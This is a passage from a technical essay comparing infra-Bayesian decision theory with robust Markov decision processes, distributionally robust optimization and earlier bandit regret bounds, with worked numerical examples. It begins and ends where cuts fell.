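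Economists had not settled the question when the forum posts appeared. Hill (2020) argued that the usual formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion. Kovach (2021) still found no obvious way to extend maxmin preferences to choices over time. Kosoy was right to correct the forum participant who thought that nobody had proposed a good rule, but the field had not accepted any proposed rule.

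## How close is infra-Bayesianism to robust Markov decision processes and distributionally robust optimization?

If an agent already knows its credal sets and can observe the state of the world, infra-Bayesian planning is a problem that operations researchers call a robust Markov decision process and had solved by 2005. Making a single choice with a credal set is likewise a standard problem in distributionally robust optimization. The theories differ more in how the agent gets its sets, in what a-measures can express that a credal set can't, and in how they treat environments that predict the agent's choices.

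### Planning against uncertain transitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of decisions over time. At each step the agent sees a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state s′ then follows a distribution P(s, a), which depends only on s and a. If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the value V(s) of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

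V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ · E_{P(s,a)}(V(s′)) ]

Planners usually have to estimate P, and the best policy can be very sensitive to their errors, as Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A robust MDP replaces each distribution P(s, a) with a set U(s, a). "Nature", an imaginary opponent, picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent:

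V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ · min_{p∈U(s,a)} E_p(V(s′)) ]

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Without discounting, the expected value is between 6 and 8, so the robust value is 6. A planner who used the midpoint probability would value the action at 7 and choose it over a sure 6.5, while a robust planner would take the 6.5.

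*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces this approach to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most later work builds on results from Nilim and El Ghaoui and from Iyengar, whose *Robust dynamic programming* appeared as a technical report in 2002 and a journal article in 2005. Iyengar proved robust counterparts of the main results about ordinary MDPs, for both finite and infinite horizons. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that robustness adds almost no computation. In their route-planning example, robust planning greatly improved the worst-case expected travel time even when the planner had only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

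Iyengar's results require *rectangularity*, which means that nature chooses the probabilities separately at every state and action. This can make the model too pessimistic. Suppose two consecutive steps each give a reward of 10 or 0. The chance of the 10 is p at the first step and 1 − p at the second, for some p between 0.6 and 0.8. The expected total is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for every p. In a rectangular model, nature can use p = 0.6 at the first step and p = 0.8 at the second, which lowers the worst-case expected total to 6 + 2 = 8.

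Epstein and Schneider's condition on priors is also called rectangularity and has the same drawback. They treat it as sufficient for dynamic consistency under ambiguity, as do Rasouli and Saghafian in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Other work in operations research, including the 2018 paper, has tried to do without rectangularity.

### The same model on the Alignment Forum

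The forum post *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* defines a "supra-MDP" as an MDP whose transitions are credal sets. In its example, conservationists decide whether to manage a population of Sumatran tigers. With management, the yearly chance of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the chance is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well the tigers' habitats connect. If a surviving population is worth 1, the expected value is 0.94 with management and at least 0.8 without it, so management is worth 0.14 to a group that plans for the worst case. At the midpoint of the interval, it would be worth only 0.08.

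This is a robust MDP with convex sets, written in terms of losses instead of rewards. The post computes the best policy by working backwards from the last step, and proves that an infinite-horizon problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Both results are translations of results that Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005. The post doesn't mention them or the term "robust MDP", but it does cite *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), which describes robust MDPs as the basis of its approach and would have led readers to the missing citation.

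The post also explains how such sets can arise from a model that is too large to handle. Suppose the full MDP has two states that the agent lacks the resources to distinguish, and the same action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.6 from one and 0.8 from the other. Merging them produces a single state with the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. Any guarantee a policy achieves in the merged model also holds in the full one, because nature can reproduce any behavior of the full model. This directly addresses the alignment theorists' worry about realizability.

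Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also concern whole histories, in which case they needn't be rectangular. The post handles these by adding hidden states. Nature chooses an environment at the start, and the hidden state records it along with everything that has happened since. In the two-step example, the hidden state would record p, so nature couldn't change it halfway. The post proves that hypotheses of this general kind are equivalent to supra-MDPs with hidden states. The construction doesn't make computation easier, though, because its state space contains every compatible environment and every possible history.

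### One decision against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization covers a single decision x whose reward depends on an uncertain quantity ξ:

choose x to maximise min_{Q∈U} E_Q(r(x, ξ))

The set U is called the *ambiguity set*, and researchers usually build it in one of three ways. The last column of the table shows how each would turn an estimate of 0.7 into a lowest chance of 0.6 in the example with payoffs of 10 and 0.

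| Type of set | What it contains | What gives a lowest chance of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moment | Distributions whose mean, variance or similar quantities satisfy stated limits | A mean payoff of at least 6 |
| Divergence | Distributions within a stated divergence of the estimate, often the Kullback–Leibler divergence | A divergence of at most about 0.023 |
| Wasserstein | Distributions that one can reach from the estimate by moving probability at limited cost, where cost is probability times distance | A cost of at most 1, which moves 0.1 of the probability a distance of 10 |

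The choice between a Kullback–Leibler set and a Wasserstein set hardly matters with two outcomes, but it can matter with more. Suppose the data contain no loss of 100. A Kullback–Leibler set around the data excludes such a loss, because its members can only reweight outcomes that occurred. A Wasserstein set with a distance limit of 1 allows it, because moving 1% of the probability from 0 to −100 shifts the distribution by a distance of exactly 1.

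All three kinds of set are convex, and with finitely many outcomes they are also closed if their limits include the boundary. Each is then a credal set, and the formula above is maximin expected utility. If U isn't convex, its closed convex hull can replace it. Each step of the robust Bellman equation is a problem of this form, with V(s′) as the reward.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, cites Gilboa and Schmeidler for maximin and Satia and Lave for the opposite rule, which assumes the best case. So at least one writer on imprecise probability already knew both the economists' rule and the operations researchers' 1973 paper.

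Troffaes's example also shows that maximin can, oddly, choose a bet that is not the best under any single probability. A coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and the agent can choose among six bets, including one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, one that pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that pays 2.35 either way. Maximin chooses the sure 2.35. If the agent can randomise, it does better by taking the 3-or-2 bet with probability 0.8 and the 0-or-4 bet otherwise, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2.4. An infra-Bayesian agent with the same credal set would make the same choices.

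### Offsets as penalties

Credal sets treat every distribution as either fully admissible or excluded. The variational preferences that the economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini characterised in 2006 are more gradual, because a penalty c(p) makes some distributions less of a threat than others:

V(f) = min_p [ E_p(f) + c(p) ]

Here f is the reward, measured in utility. Nature minimizes the expected reward plus the penalty, so it avoids distributions with high penalties. If the penalty is 22.6 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate of 0.7, nature chooses a chance of 0.6, even though no fixed boundary limits its choice. The action is then worth 6 plus a penalty of about 0.51.

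An elementary derivation, which does not come from a published source, shows why infradistributions whose a-measures all have scale 1 take this form too.

1. With λ = 1, the lower expectation of f is the infimum of E_μ(f) + b over all pairs (μ, b) in the infradistribution.
2. For a given μ, only the smallest offset matters. Call it c(μ), and set c(μ) to infinity if μ appears in no pair.
3. The lower expectation is then the infimum over μ of E_μ(f) + c(μ), which is the variational formula.
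4. Normalisation makes a constant reward of 0 worth 0, so the smallest penalty is 0. Because the infradistribution is convex and closed, c is convex and has no upward jumps at its limits. These are the conditions that economists place on the penalty.

To go in the other direction, start from a penalty c and take every pair (μ, b) with b ≥ c(μ).

Financial mathematicians have another version. A *convex risk measure* ρ(X) is the amount of cash that would make a risky position X acceptable, and its standard representation is

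ρ(X) = sup_Q [ E_Q(−X) − α(Q) ]

where α is a penalty. Reversing the sign gives −ρ(X) = inf_Q [ E_Q(X) + α(Q) ], which is the variational formula with money in place of utility. If α is always 0 or infinity, only membership of a set matters. Such measures are called *coherent*, and they correspond to credal sets.

Because of their scale factors, infradistributions can violate a condition that variational preferences and convex risk measures both impose, which is that adding a sure amount to the reward raises its value by that full amount. For example, consider an infradistribution generated by two a-measures, (0.5μ, 0.5) and (ν, 0). If a reward has expected value 0 under μ and 0.8 under ν, its lower expectation is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.5. Adding a sure 0.2 to the reward changes the two values to 0.6 and 1, so the lower expectation rises by only 0.1.

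| Model | Value of a reward f | Effect of adding a sure m | Effect of halving every reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credal set, distributionally robust optimization | min E_p(f) over p in C | Value rises by m | Value halves |
| Variational preferences, convex risk measure with its sign reversed | min E_p(f) + c(p) over all p | Value rises by m | Value may not halve |
| General infradistribution | inf λE_μ(f) + b over its a-measures | Value may rise by more or less than m | Value may not halve |

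All these formulas rest on the fact from convex analysis that a suitably continuous concave function is the lower envelope of the affine functions above it. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) derives the economists' theorems from the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result of this kind. Diffractor and Vanessa also built their theory around a duality theorem. Anyone who knows some convex analysis and wants a cautious way to value uncertain rewards is likely to arrive at similar formulas, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

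The fields use the penalty for different purposes, though. Kosoy and Appel needed offsets for updating, while *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* uses the penalty to address a concern much closer to non-realizability. The decision-maker has a set Q of models but suspects that none is exactly right, so it also considers distributions outside Q and penalises each by its distance from Q. Economists thus had their own formal treatment of an agent whose models are all wrong, and it used the same components as an infradistribution.

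### Known sets and learned sets

Appel and Kosoy depart from robust MDPs mainly in their treatment of learning. They write that most research on reinforcement learning with robust MDPs assumes that each uncertainty set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains in the MDP formed by those centres. This suits an engineer who trains a robot in a simulator and wants it to cope with somewhat different conditions outside, but it requires an accurate simulator.

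Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. Their agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action, and learns by acting in the real environment. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict its own movements and the objects it handles with ordinary probabilities, but it has only sets of probabilities for what people will do. They credit one earlier work with having an agent learn from the robust process itself, but there each transition follows either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knows. They also use the equivalence between robust MDPs and two-player zero-sum games, so earlier work by Tian and colleagues on unknown games is relevant.

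Operations researchers don't always take the set as given, either. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a record of past transitions to construct a set that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen confidence, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that set. This set comes from experience, but it represents estimation error.

The difference appears as data accumulate. Suppose the better state followed in 7,000 of 10,000 trials. If the probability is the same in every trial, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.691 to 0.709, and the robust value rises from 6 to about 6.9. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses allow nature to choose a new probability each time, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. If the agent knows only that the probability stays between 0.6 and 0.8, its guarantee for the next trial remains 6 however much data it has.

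Their agent can still benefit from a more favorable environment. Suppose its hypothesis class also includes the hypothesis that the probability is always 0.7, and this is true. The interval hypothesis is then also true, but low regret against the narrower hypothesis requires an average reward close to 7. So the agent learns which constraints it can rely on and stays cautious about whatever those constraints leave undetermined.

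### Environments that predict the agent

Troffaes assumes that the uncertain outcome doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Standard robust MDPs let the transition depend on the current action, but not on what the agent would have done elsewhere. Newcomb's problem violates Troffaes's assumption because the uncertain outcome depends entirely on the agent's decision. The agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding $1. Omega, the perfect predictor from counterfactual mugging, has put $100 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

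Maximin over Omega's two possible predictions recommends both boxes, because that guarantees $1 and taking one guarantees nothing. The Nirvana trick changes the payoffs where Omega is wrong. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* works through it as follows:

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $100 | Infinite reward (instead of $0) | $100 |
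| Both boxes | Infinite reward (instead of $101) | $1 | $1 |

Nature therefore always makes the prediction correct, and the agent takes one box. In the general construction, *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* defines one environment for each policy the agent might have, with the prediction built in. Each environment still responds only to actions. Policy matters because nature observes the agent's policy before selecting an environment.

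Deleting the cells where Omega is wrong would give the same arithmetic. In that form, the trick is distributionally robust optimization with an ambiguity set that depends on the decision, U(x) instead of U. A commenter on the distillation similarly objected that the method matches evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the state of the world, once the agent gives no credence to wrong predictions. The post's author agreed about Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent that has already seen the coin refuses to pay.

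Deleting the cells and adding infinite rewards both depend on Omega's errors becoming visible. In a version with two transparent boxes, Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1 behind on seeing that box full. Even if the agent would leave the $1, nature can choose the environment in which Omega predicted otherwise and left the second box empty. The agent then never sees the second box full, so its actions never contradict the prediction and no infinite reward follows. The most it can guarantee is $1, by taking both boxes when the second is empty, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn $100.

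The theory therefore requires *pseudocausality*, which roughly means that the environment can't punish a policy for what it would do in situations that never arise. Adding a little noise restores this property. If Omega always has some chance of filling the box by mistake, a false prediction carries some chance of an infinite reward, so nature avoids false predictions.

Diffractor and Vanessa also proposed a version in which Nirvana is worth the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* develops something close to this. It measures losses between 0 and 1 and removes the probability of any branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction. Nature wants high losses, and a missing branch contributes none. If a fraction λ of the probability remains, the loss is λE_μ(L). With the reward defined as 1 − L, this becomes

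1 − λE_μ(L) = λE_μ(1 − L) + (1 − λ)

This is an a-measure with scale λ and offset 1 − λ, like (0.5μ, 0.5) in the earlier example, so the missing probability receives the maximum reward. The feature that takes infradistributions beyond variational preferences therefore also helps represent predictors.

The finite version handles Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, but it solves the noisy transparent-box problem only when the problem is repeated. If the box has a 1% chance of being filled by mistake in each round, nature can maintain a false prediction for one round with a 99% chance of not being contradicted. Over 500 rounds that chance falls below 1%, and the right policy eventually does best.

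Scaled probabilities also have a precedent. A commenter on the post noted that they correspond one to one with the weighted probability measures that Halpern and Leung had studied. A proponent of infra-Bayesianism replied that the decision rules differ, since Halpern and Leung minimise weighted regret while infra-Bayesian agents maximise a weighted worst-case utility. The proponent also argued that the regret rule works poorly with learning. Infra-Bayesianism remains distinctive in using these objects to model prediction and in its theorem that the method finds the optimal policy in the long run whenever pseudocausality holds.

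### What the 2026 experiments compared

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems without changing states, and ran it in four settings. They used one to check the code by giving the agent a single a-measure. Its choices and regret exactly matched a Bayesian agent's on four two-armed bandits, which offer a repeated choice between two options.

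The main test of Knightian uncertainty uses two arms that each pay 1 or 0. Before every step, an unknown process resets each arm's chance of paying 1, keeping the first arm's chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected reward can fall short of the better arm's by at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm.

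Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the permitted range, some of which chose the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. Any robust planner given the two intervals would make the same choice, because it would compare the same lower bounds, 0.3 and 0.4.

Their version of Newcomb's problem puts $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box is worth $10α on average and taking both is worth $(11 − 10α), so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switched at that threshold. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. It only had to pick the policy with the highest expected reward, so this experiment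 didn't test the Nirvana trick.

The fourth setting does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which arm is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to this. Regret is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

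| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.60 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.60 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.40 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that currently looks best. Versions that explored by Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, did about as badly with the wrong prior. Caution clearly helped when the prior was badly wrong, but it greatly increased regret in safe worlds. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.60 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm.

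Aryal and colleagues cite Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui, Levi and Walley as closely related work, but their four experiments included only Bayesian agents for comparison, not robust or credal ones. The most informative addition would be an agent that applies maximin to an ordinary credal set and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. If it did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the fourth setting, the benefit would come from worst-case reasoning, which all these fields share, and the offsets and scale factors would have contributed nothing measurable.

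## What do the infra-Bayesian regret bounds prove beyond earlier learning theory?

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds show that a learner can discover an unknown credal set from experience and do nearly as well as if it had known the set from the start, even with infinitely many options and an adversarial environment. Earlier theorems required finitely many options, a set the learner already knew, or rewards that varied in a regular way from one option to the next. The new proofs use ordinary credal sets, without offsets or scale factors.

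### The robust bandit game

In Kosoy and Pathak's version of the game, the learner knows the available options, the possible outcomes, the reward function r, the number of rounds T and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to every option x. Before play starts, nature picks a true hypothesis h* from H and keeps it secret. Each round t then has four steps:

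1. The learner picks an option x_t.
2. Nature sees the choice and picks any distribution P_t from h*(x_t), possibly in response to earlier rounds.
3. An outcome y_t comes up at random from P_t, and the learner observes it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

The benchmark is, as before, the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis:

V* = max_x min_{P∈h*(x)} E_P(r(x, y))

and the regret is T·V* minus the learner's expected total reward. A good learner keeps this growing more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever nature does.

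Learning theorists more often compare a learner in an adversarial environment with the best fixed option in hindsight. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with a chance that could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and option B gives the same reward with a chance between 0.5 and 0.6. The highest expected reward the learner can guarantee is 0.5 a round, by choosing B, so V* = 0.5. Now suppose the chance turns out to be 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B over 1,000 rounds. A learner that always picks B has an expected total reward of 500. Its regret is 500 − 500 = 0 against V*, but 800 − 500 = 300 against A, the best fixed option in hindsight.

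The best fixed option in hindsight always earns at least T·V*, because the choices include B, which earns at least 0.5 a round whatever nature does. Any learner with low hindsight regret therefore also has low regret against V*. For two options, such a learner has existed since at least 2002, when Auer and colleagues published the Exp3 algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3 handles robust bandits with any finite number of options, so the new theory adds little to this example.

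The lower benchmark helps when there are too many options to try. Suppose the options are the numbers between 0 and 1, and each gives a reward of 0.5 except a secret one that gives 1. Choosing the secret number every time would give a total reward of 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, but no learner can expect to find it, so every learner has a hindsight regret of about 500. If the true hypothesis is only that every option gives at least 0.5 on average, then V* = 0.5 and no learner has any regret.

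Long sequences of decisions cause the same problem even if each step offers only two actions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) constructs a game that works like a combination lock with a secret code of H bits. The learner enters one bit per step and can earn the high reward only if every bit is right. The opponent scrambles what the learner sees along the way, so the problem is as hard as finding one good option among 2^H. With H = 20, there are about a million codes, and hindsight regret grows linearly for roughly the first million episodes.

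Tian and colleagues therefore measure regret against the game's minimax value, which counts against the learner only the rewards that the opponent couldn't have withheld. They trace this benchmark to Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2002 and Xie and colleagues in 2020. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband also used it in 2021 for repeated matrix games, which Kosoy shows to be a special case of the robust bandit. Kosoy and Pathak mention a counterpart in supervised learning by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, with hypotheses that allow a set of labels for each case. The benchmark therefore predates the infra-Bayesian bounds, and most of their novelty is in learning which credal set belongs to which option.

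### Traffic lights and the linear setting

Kosoy's main example is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The learner chooses how long each light stays red or green, then observes the number of trips on each road. Its reward is minus the total time that drivers spend waiting. The average number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the average number of trips to the beach and cinema combined. The split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including the timing of the lights.

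Suppose both junctions run on a 60-second cycle, and leisure trips average 0.8 in total and crossing trips 0.4, in some convenient unit. If one leisure road has a longer red light than the other, the worst case is that everyone takes that road. Giving both leisure roads 30 seconds of red provides the best guarantee, because how drivers split between them then no longer affects the waiting time. If everyone goes to the beach all summer, the best setting in hindsight would be 20 seconds of red on the beach road and an almost permanent red on the empty cinema road. Under the maximin benchmark, the learner doesn't have to match that result.

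Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this problem. Stochastic bandits assume that each option has a fixed average reward, and adversarial linear bandits assume that the reward is linear in the option. But drivers here might change their behaviour abruptly when a light passes some threshold. The learner doesn't need to explore in this example, because the trip counts reveal both constants whatever the lights do. It does need to explore in Kosoy's medical example, in which a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. The chance of one symptom depends on the doses and an unknown trait of the patient, while another symptom may follow any pattern.

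In the general linear setting, a hypothesis is a vector θ with Z coordinates. For each option x, θ determines W equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The equations are linear in θ and in the outcome separately. Nature may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies them. The traffic example has two equations, one for crossing trips and one for the sum of leisure trips.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), works in cycles:

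1. Among the hypotheses that it hasn't ruled out, find the one with the highest maximin value.
2. Play that hypothesis's best option repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Stop once the average is precise enough to cut the set of remaining hypotheses substantially.
4. Discard every hypothesis that misses the average by more than the sampling noise allows, and start again.

The algorithm acts on the most favorable hypothesis still in the set, but assumes the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows. As long as the true hypothesis remains in the set, the chosen hypothesis has a worst-case value of at least V*. If the average outcome fits the chosen hypothesis, the learner receives roughly that value and has little regret. If the average doesn't fit, the learner can discard hypotheses. Kosoy shows that each cut removes at least 13% of the set's volume, or of its convex hull's volume if the set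 isn't convex. In a space with Z dimensions, this can happen only about Z² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the set is too thin for the remaining uncertainty to add much regret.

The resulting bound on regret, leaving out a smaller term that doesn't grow with √T, is

Õ( Z² · W^(5/6) · (R / sine) · √T )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R resembles a condition number, a measure of how much a calculation amplifies small errors. The sine measures how squarely the solutions of a hypothesis's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze it, a tiny error in θ can change what nature is able to do. For example, a line at distance 0.99 from the centre of a disc of radius 1 crosses the disc along a chord 0.28 long, but a line at distance 1 touches it at a single point. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that no guarantee stated in these terms can drop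 Z, R or the sine.

The regret can grow as slowly as ln T if there is a *gap* g between good and bad options. It is enough that, under every hypothesis, the best option's worst case exceeds every inferior option's best case by at least g. Options A and B above fail this demanding test because A's best case is 0.9 and B's worst case is 0.5. They would pass with a gap of 0.1 if A's range were 0.2 to 0.4.

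The logarithmic bound also has large coefficients. For a repeated matrix game in which each player has two moves, the factor multiplying ln T is about 2,580/g, even ignoring constants. With g = 0.1, the bound falls below the √(2T) bound of an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm only after more than 200 billion rounds. It shows that fast learning is possible in principle, but gives little information about games of realistic length.

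A more serious restriction is that the hypotheses must be equations. Partial knowledge is often an inequality, such as "this quantity averages at least c", and Kosoy shows that unknown inequalities can be very hard to learn. In one family, where outcomes lie in a ball of dimension D, regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.8 in 11 dimensions and T^0.9 in 21. Even a simple family of partial descriptions can therefore be almost unlearnable in practice.

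### Adapting the decision-estimation coefficient

For stochastic linear bandits, IUCB guarantees regret of order Z²√T. Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already achieved Z√T in 2008, so the general theory gave a weaker bound for the special case it extended. Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor of Z by starting from the decision-estimation coefficient instead.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced the coefficient to measure how hard a class of ordinary probabilistic models is to learn. The learner has a current estimate M̄ and chooses a distribution p over actions, and an opponent then picks the model M that is worst for it:

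min_p max_M E_{a∼p}[ regret of a under M − γ · D²(M(a), M̄(a)) ]

D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and γ sets how much the learner values information. The coefficient is small if the learner can choose actions that either earn nearly as much as possible or reveal that its estimate is wrong.

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) gives a later version of the coefficient, which replaces the weight γ with a limit ε and ignores models further than ε from the estimate. *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a simpler distance, the difference in average reward, which makes an example easy to compute. Suppose the estimate is that option A gives an average reward of 0.5 and B gives 0.4, and the only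 alternative is that B gives 0.6. Let ε = 0.02, and let q be the probability that the learner tries B.

- If the estimate is right, trying B costs 0.1 each time, or 0.1q per round.
- If the alternative is right, the average squared difference is 0.2²·q = 0.04q. This exceeds ε² = 0.0004 once q is above 0.01, so the alternative no longer counts.

The learner should therefore set q just above 0.01, which makes the coefficient about 0.001. In the theory, ε = 0.02 corresponds to 1/ε² = 2,500 rounds. Over those rounds the learner tries B about 25 times, for a total regret of about 2.5. Roughly 25 trials are needed to tell 0.4 from 0.6. In general, T times the coefficient gives the best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors in T and in the number of models.

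Appel and Kosoy change three parts of the definition to allow credal sets. The distance becomes one-directional:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max_{μ∈Ψ} min_{ν∈Φ} D(μ, ν)

This distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, if the learner estimates a chance of 0.7, a hypothesis that allows any chance from 0.6 to 0.8 is at distance zero because it could have produced the same data. A hypothesis that fixes the chance at 0.8 is at a nonzero distance.

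They also compute the learner's reward from its estimate rather than from each hypothesis's worst case, since nature may be kinder than the worst case. And they soften the limit. In their *fuzzy* coefficient, a hypothesis just beyond ε still counts with reduced weight, so that one at twice the permitted squared distance can count for half. In full, it is

min_p max_m Σ_M m(M) · E_{a∼p}[V_M − f(a)], subject to Σ_M m(M) · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

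where V_M is the maximin value of M, f(a) is the reward that the estimate predicts for a, and the weights m(M) add up to at most 1. Appel and Kosoy needed the softer limit because the 2023 algorithm gave no guarantee for hypotheses further away.

### A prediction market for credal sets

The method also needs a way to produce the estimate. A Bayesian mixture would work for ordinary models, but a credal hypothesis assigns no single probability to an outcome, so Bayes' rule does not apply. Appel and Kosoy instead simulate a prediction market, an idea they take partly from earlier work by Garrabrant and colleagues. Each hypothesis controls a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds serve as the estimate.

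Suppose the odds imply that an event has a 0.5 chance, and one hypothesis is that the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The hypothesis's bettor backs 0.6, the closest value in that range. Under the algorithm's payout rule, the bettor gains about 10% of its wealth if the event happens and loses about 10% if it doesn't. It breaks even on average if the true chance is 0.5, but its wealth grows by an average of 2% a round if the true chance is 0.6. In that case, if it began with 1/2,000 of the money and the odds stayed at 0.5, it would typically own everything after about 500 rounds. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so the odds can't stay wrong for that long. When the odds are inside the hypothesis's range, its bettor doesn't bet.

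The bettors' limited wealth keeps the estimate accurate. With 1,000 hypotheses, the expected squared distances from the estimate to the true hypothesis add up to at most ln(200,000) ≈ 12.2 with 99% probability, no matter how many rounds the learner plays. But this accuracy isn't enough. If the true hypothesis is that an option's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

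The proof handles infinitely many hypotheses by choosing a finite grid of them and widening each one's credal set slightly, so that whenever any hypothesis is true, a widened hypothesis from the grid is also true. Ordinary probabilistic models can't be widened this way because each specifies a single probability distribution.

### What the upper and lower bounds settle

Together, the two parts bound regret by about 2T times the fuzzy coefficient, plus a term of order √T for the estimate's excess optimism. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but a gap remains between the two bounds. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). The upper and lower bounds for ordinary models are much closer together.

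The bounds show which classes are learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^p for some p < 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

For linear robust bandits, the new method reduces the regret bound's dependence on dimension from Z² to Z. The number of rounds needed to guarantee average regret per round below a fixed level therefore grows as Z² instead of Z⁴, a hundredfold reduction when Z = 10. Kosoy's thesis had already used a lower bound by Dani, Hayes and Kakade to show that no guarantee in these terms can grow more slowly than Z√T, so this part of the bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The new bound still contains R, the sine and a factor of √W, and Kosoy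 had asked whether the dependence on W is necessary.

### Robust decision processes and unknown games

Appel and Kosoy's other application is to robust decision processes with unknown transition sets. An episode has H steps, each step has S possible states, and the learner has A actions. Appel and Kosoy treat a policy for a whole episode as one option and the resulting trajectory as the outcome. They prove a regret bound of Õ(H√(S³AT)) over T episodes.

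The class of all such processes has infinitely many dimensions, too many to estimate directly. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by replacing each process with a much simpler stand-in. For every state and step, the stand-in specifies one action and requires only that the immediate reward plus a value assigned to the next state average at least some constant. If the original process describes the world correctly, so does the stand-in, and a learner with low regret on the stand-in also has low regret on the original. Although the stand-ins' constraints are inequalities, the bound here remains polynomial in H, S and A.

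The best earlier bound came from Tian and colleagues. It is Õ(H²·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·T^(2/3)), and it applies because a robust decision process is a game in which the opponent's move is a response to each possible action. Their bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. It does allow rewards of up to H per episode, while Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that an episode is worth about 1 at most. Dividing by H puts both bounds on the same scale, and the remaining factors of H cancel. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller when

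S^(3/2) · A^(1/2) · T^(1/2) < S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), that is, when T > S⁷A

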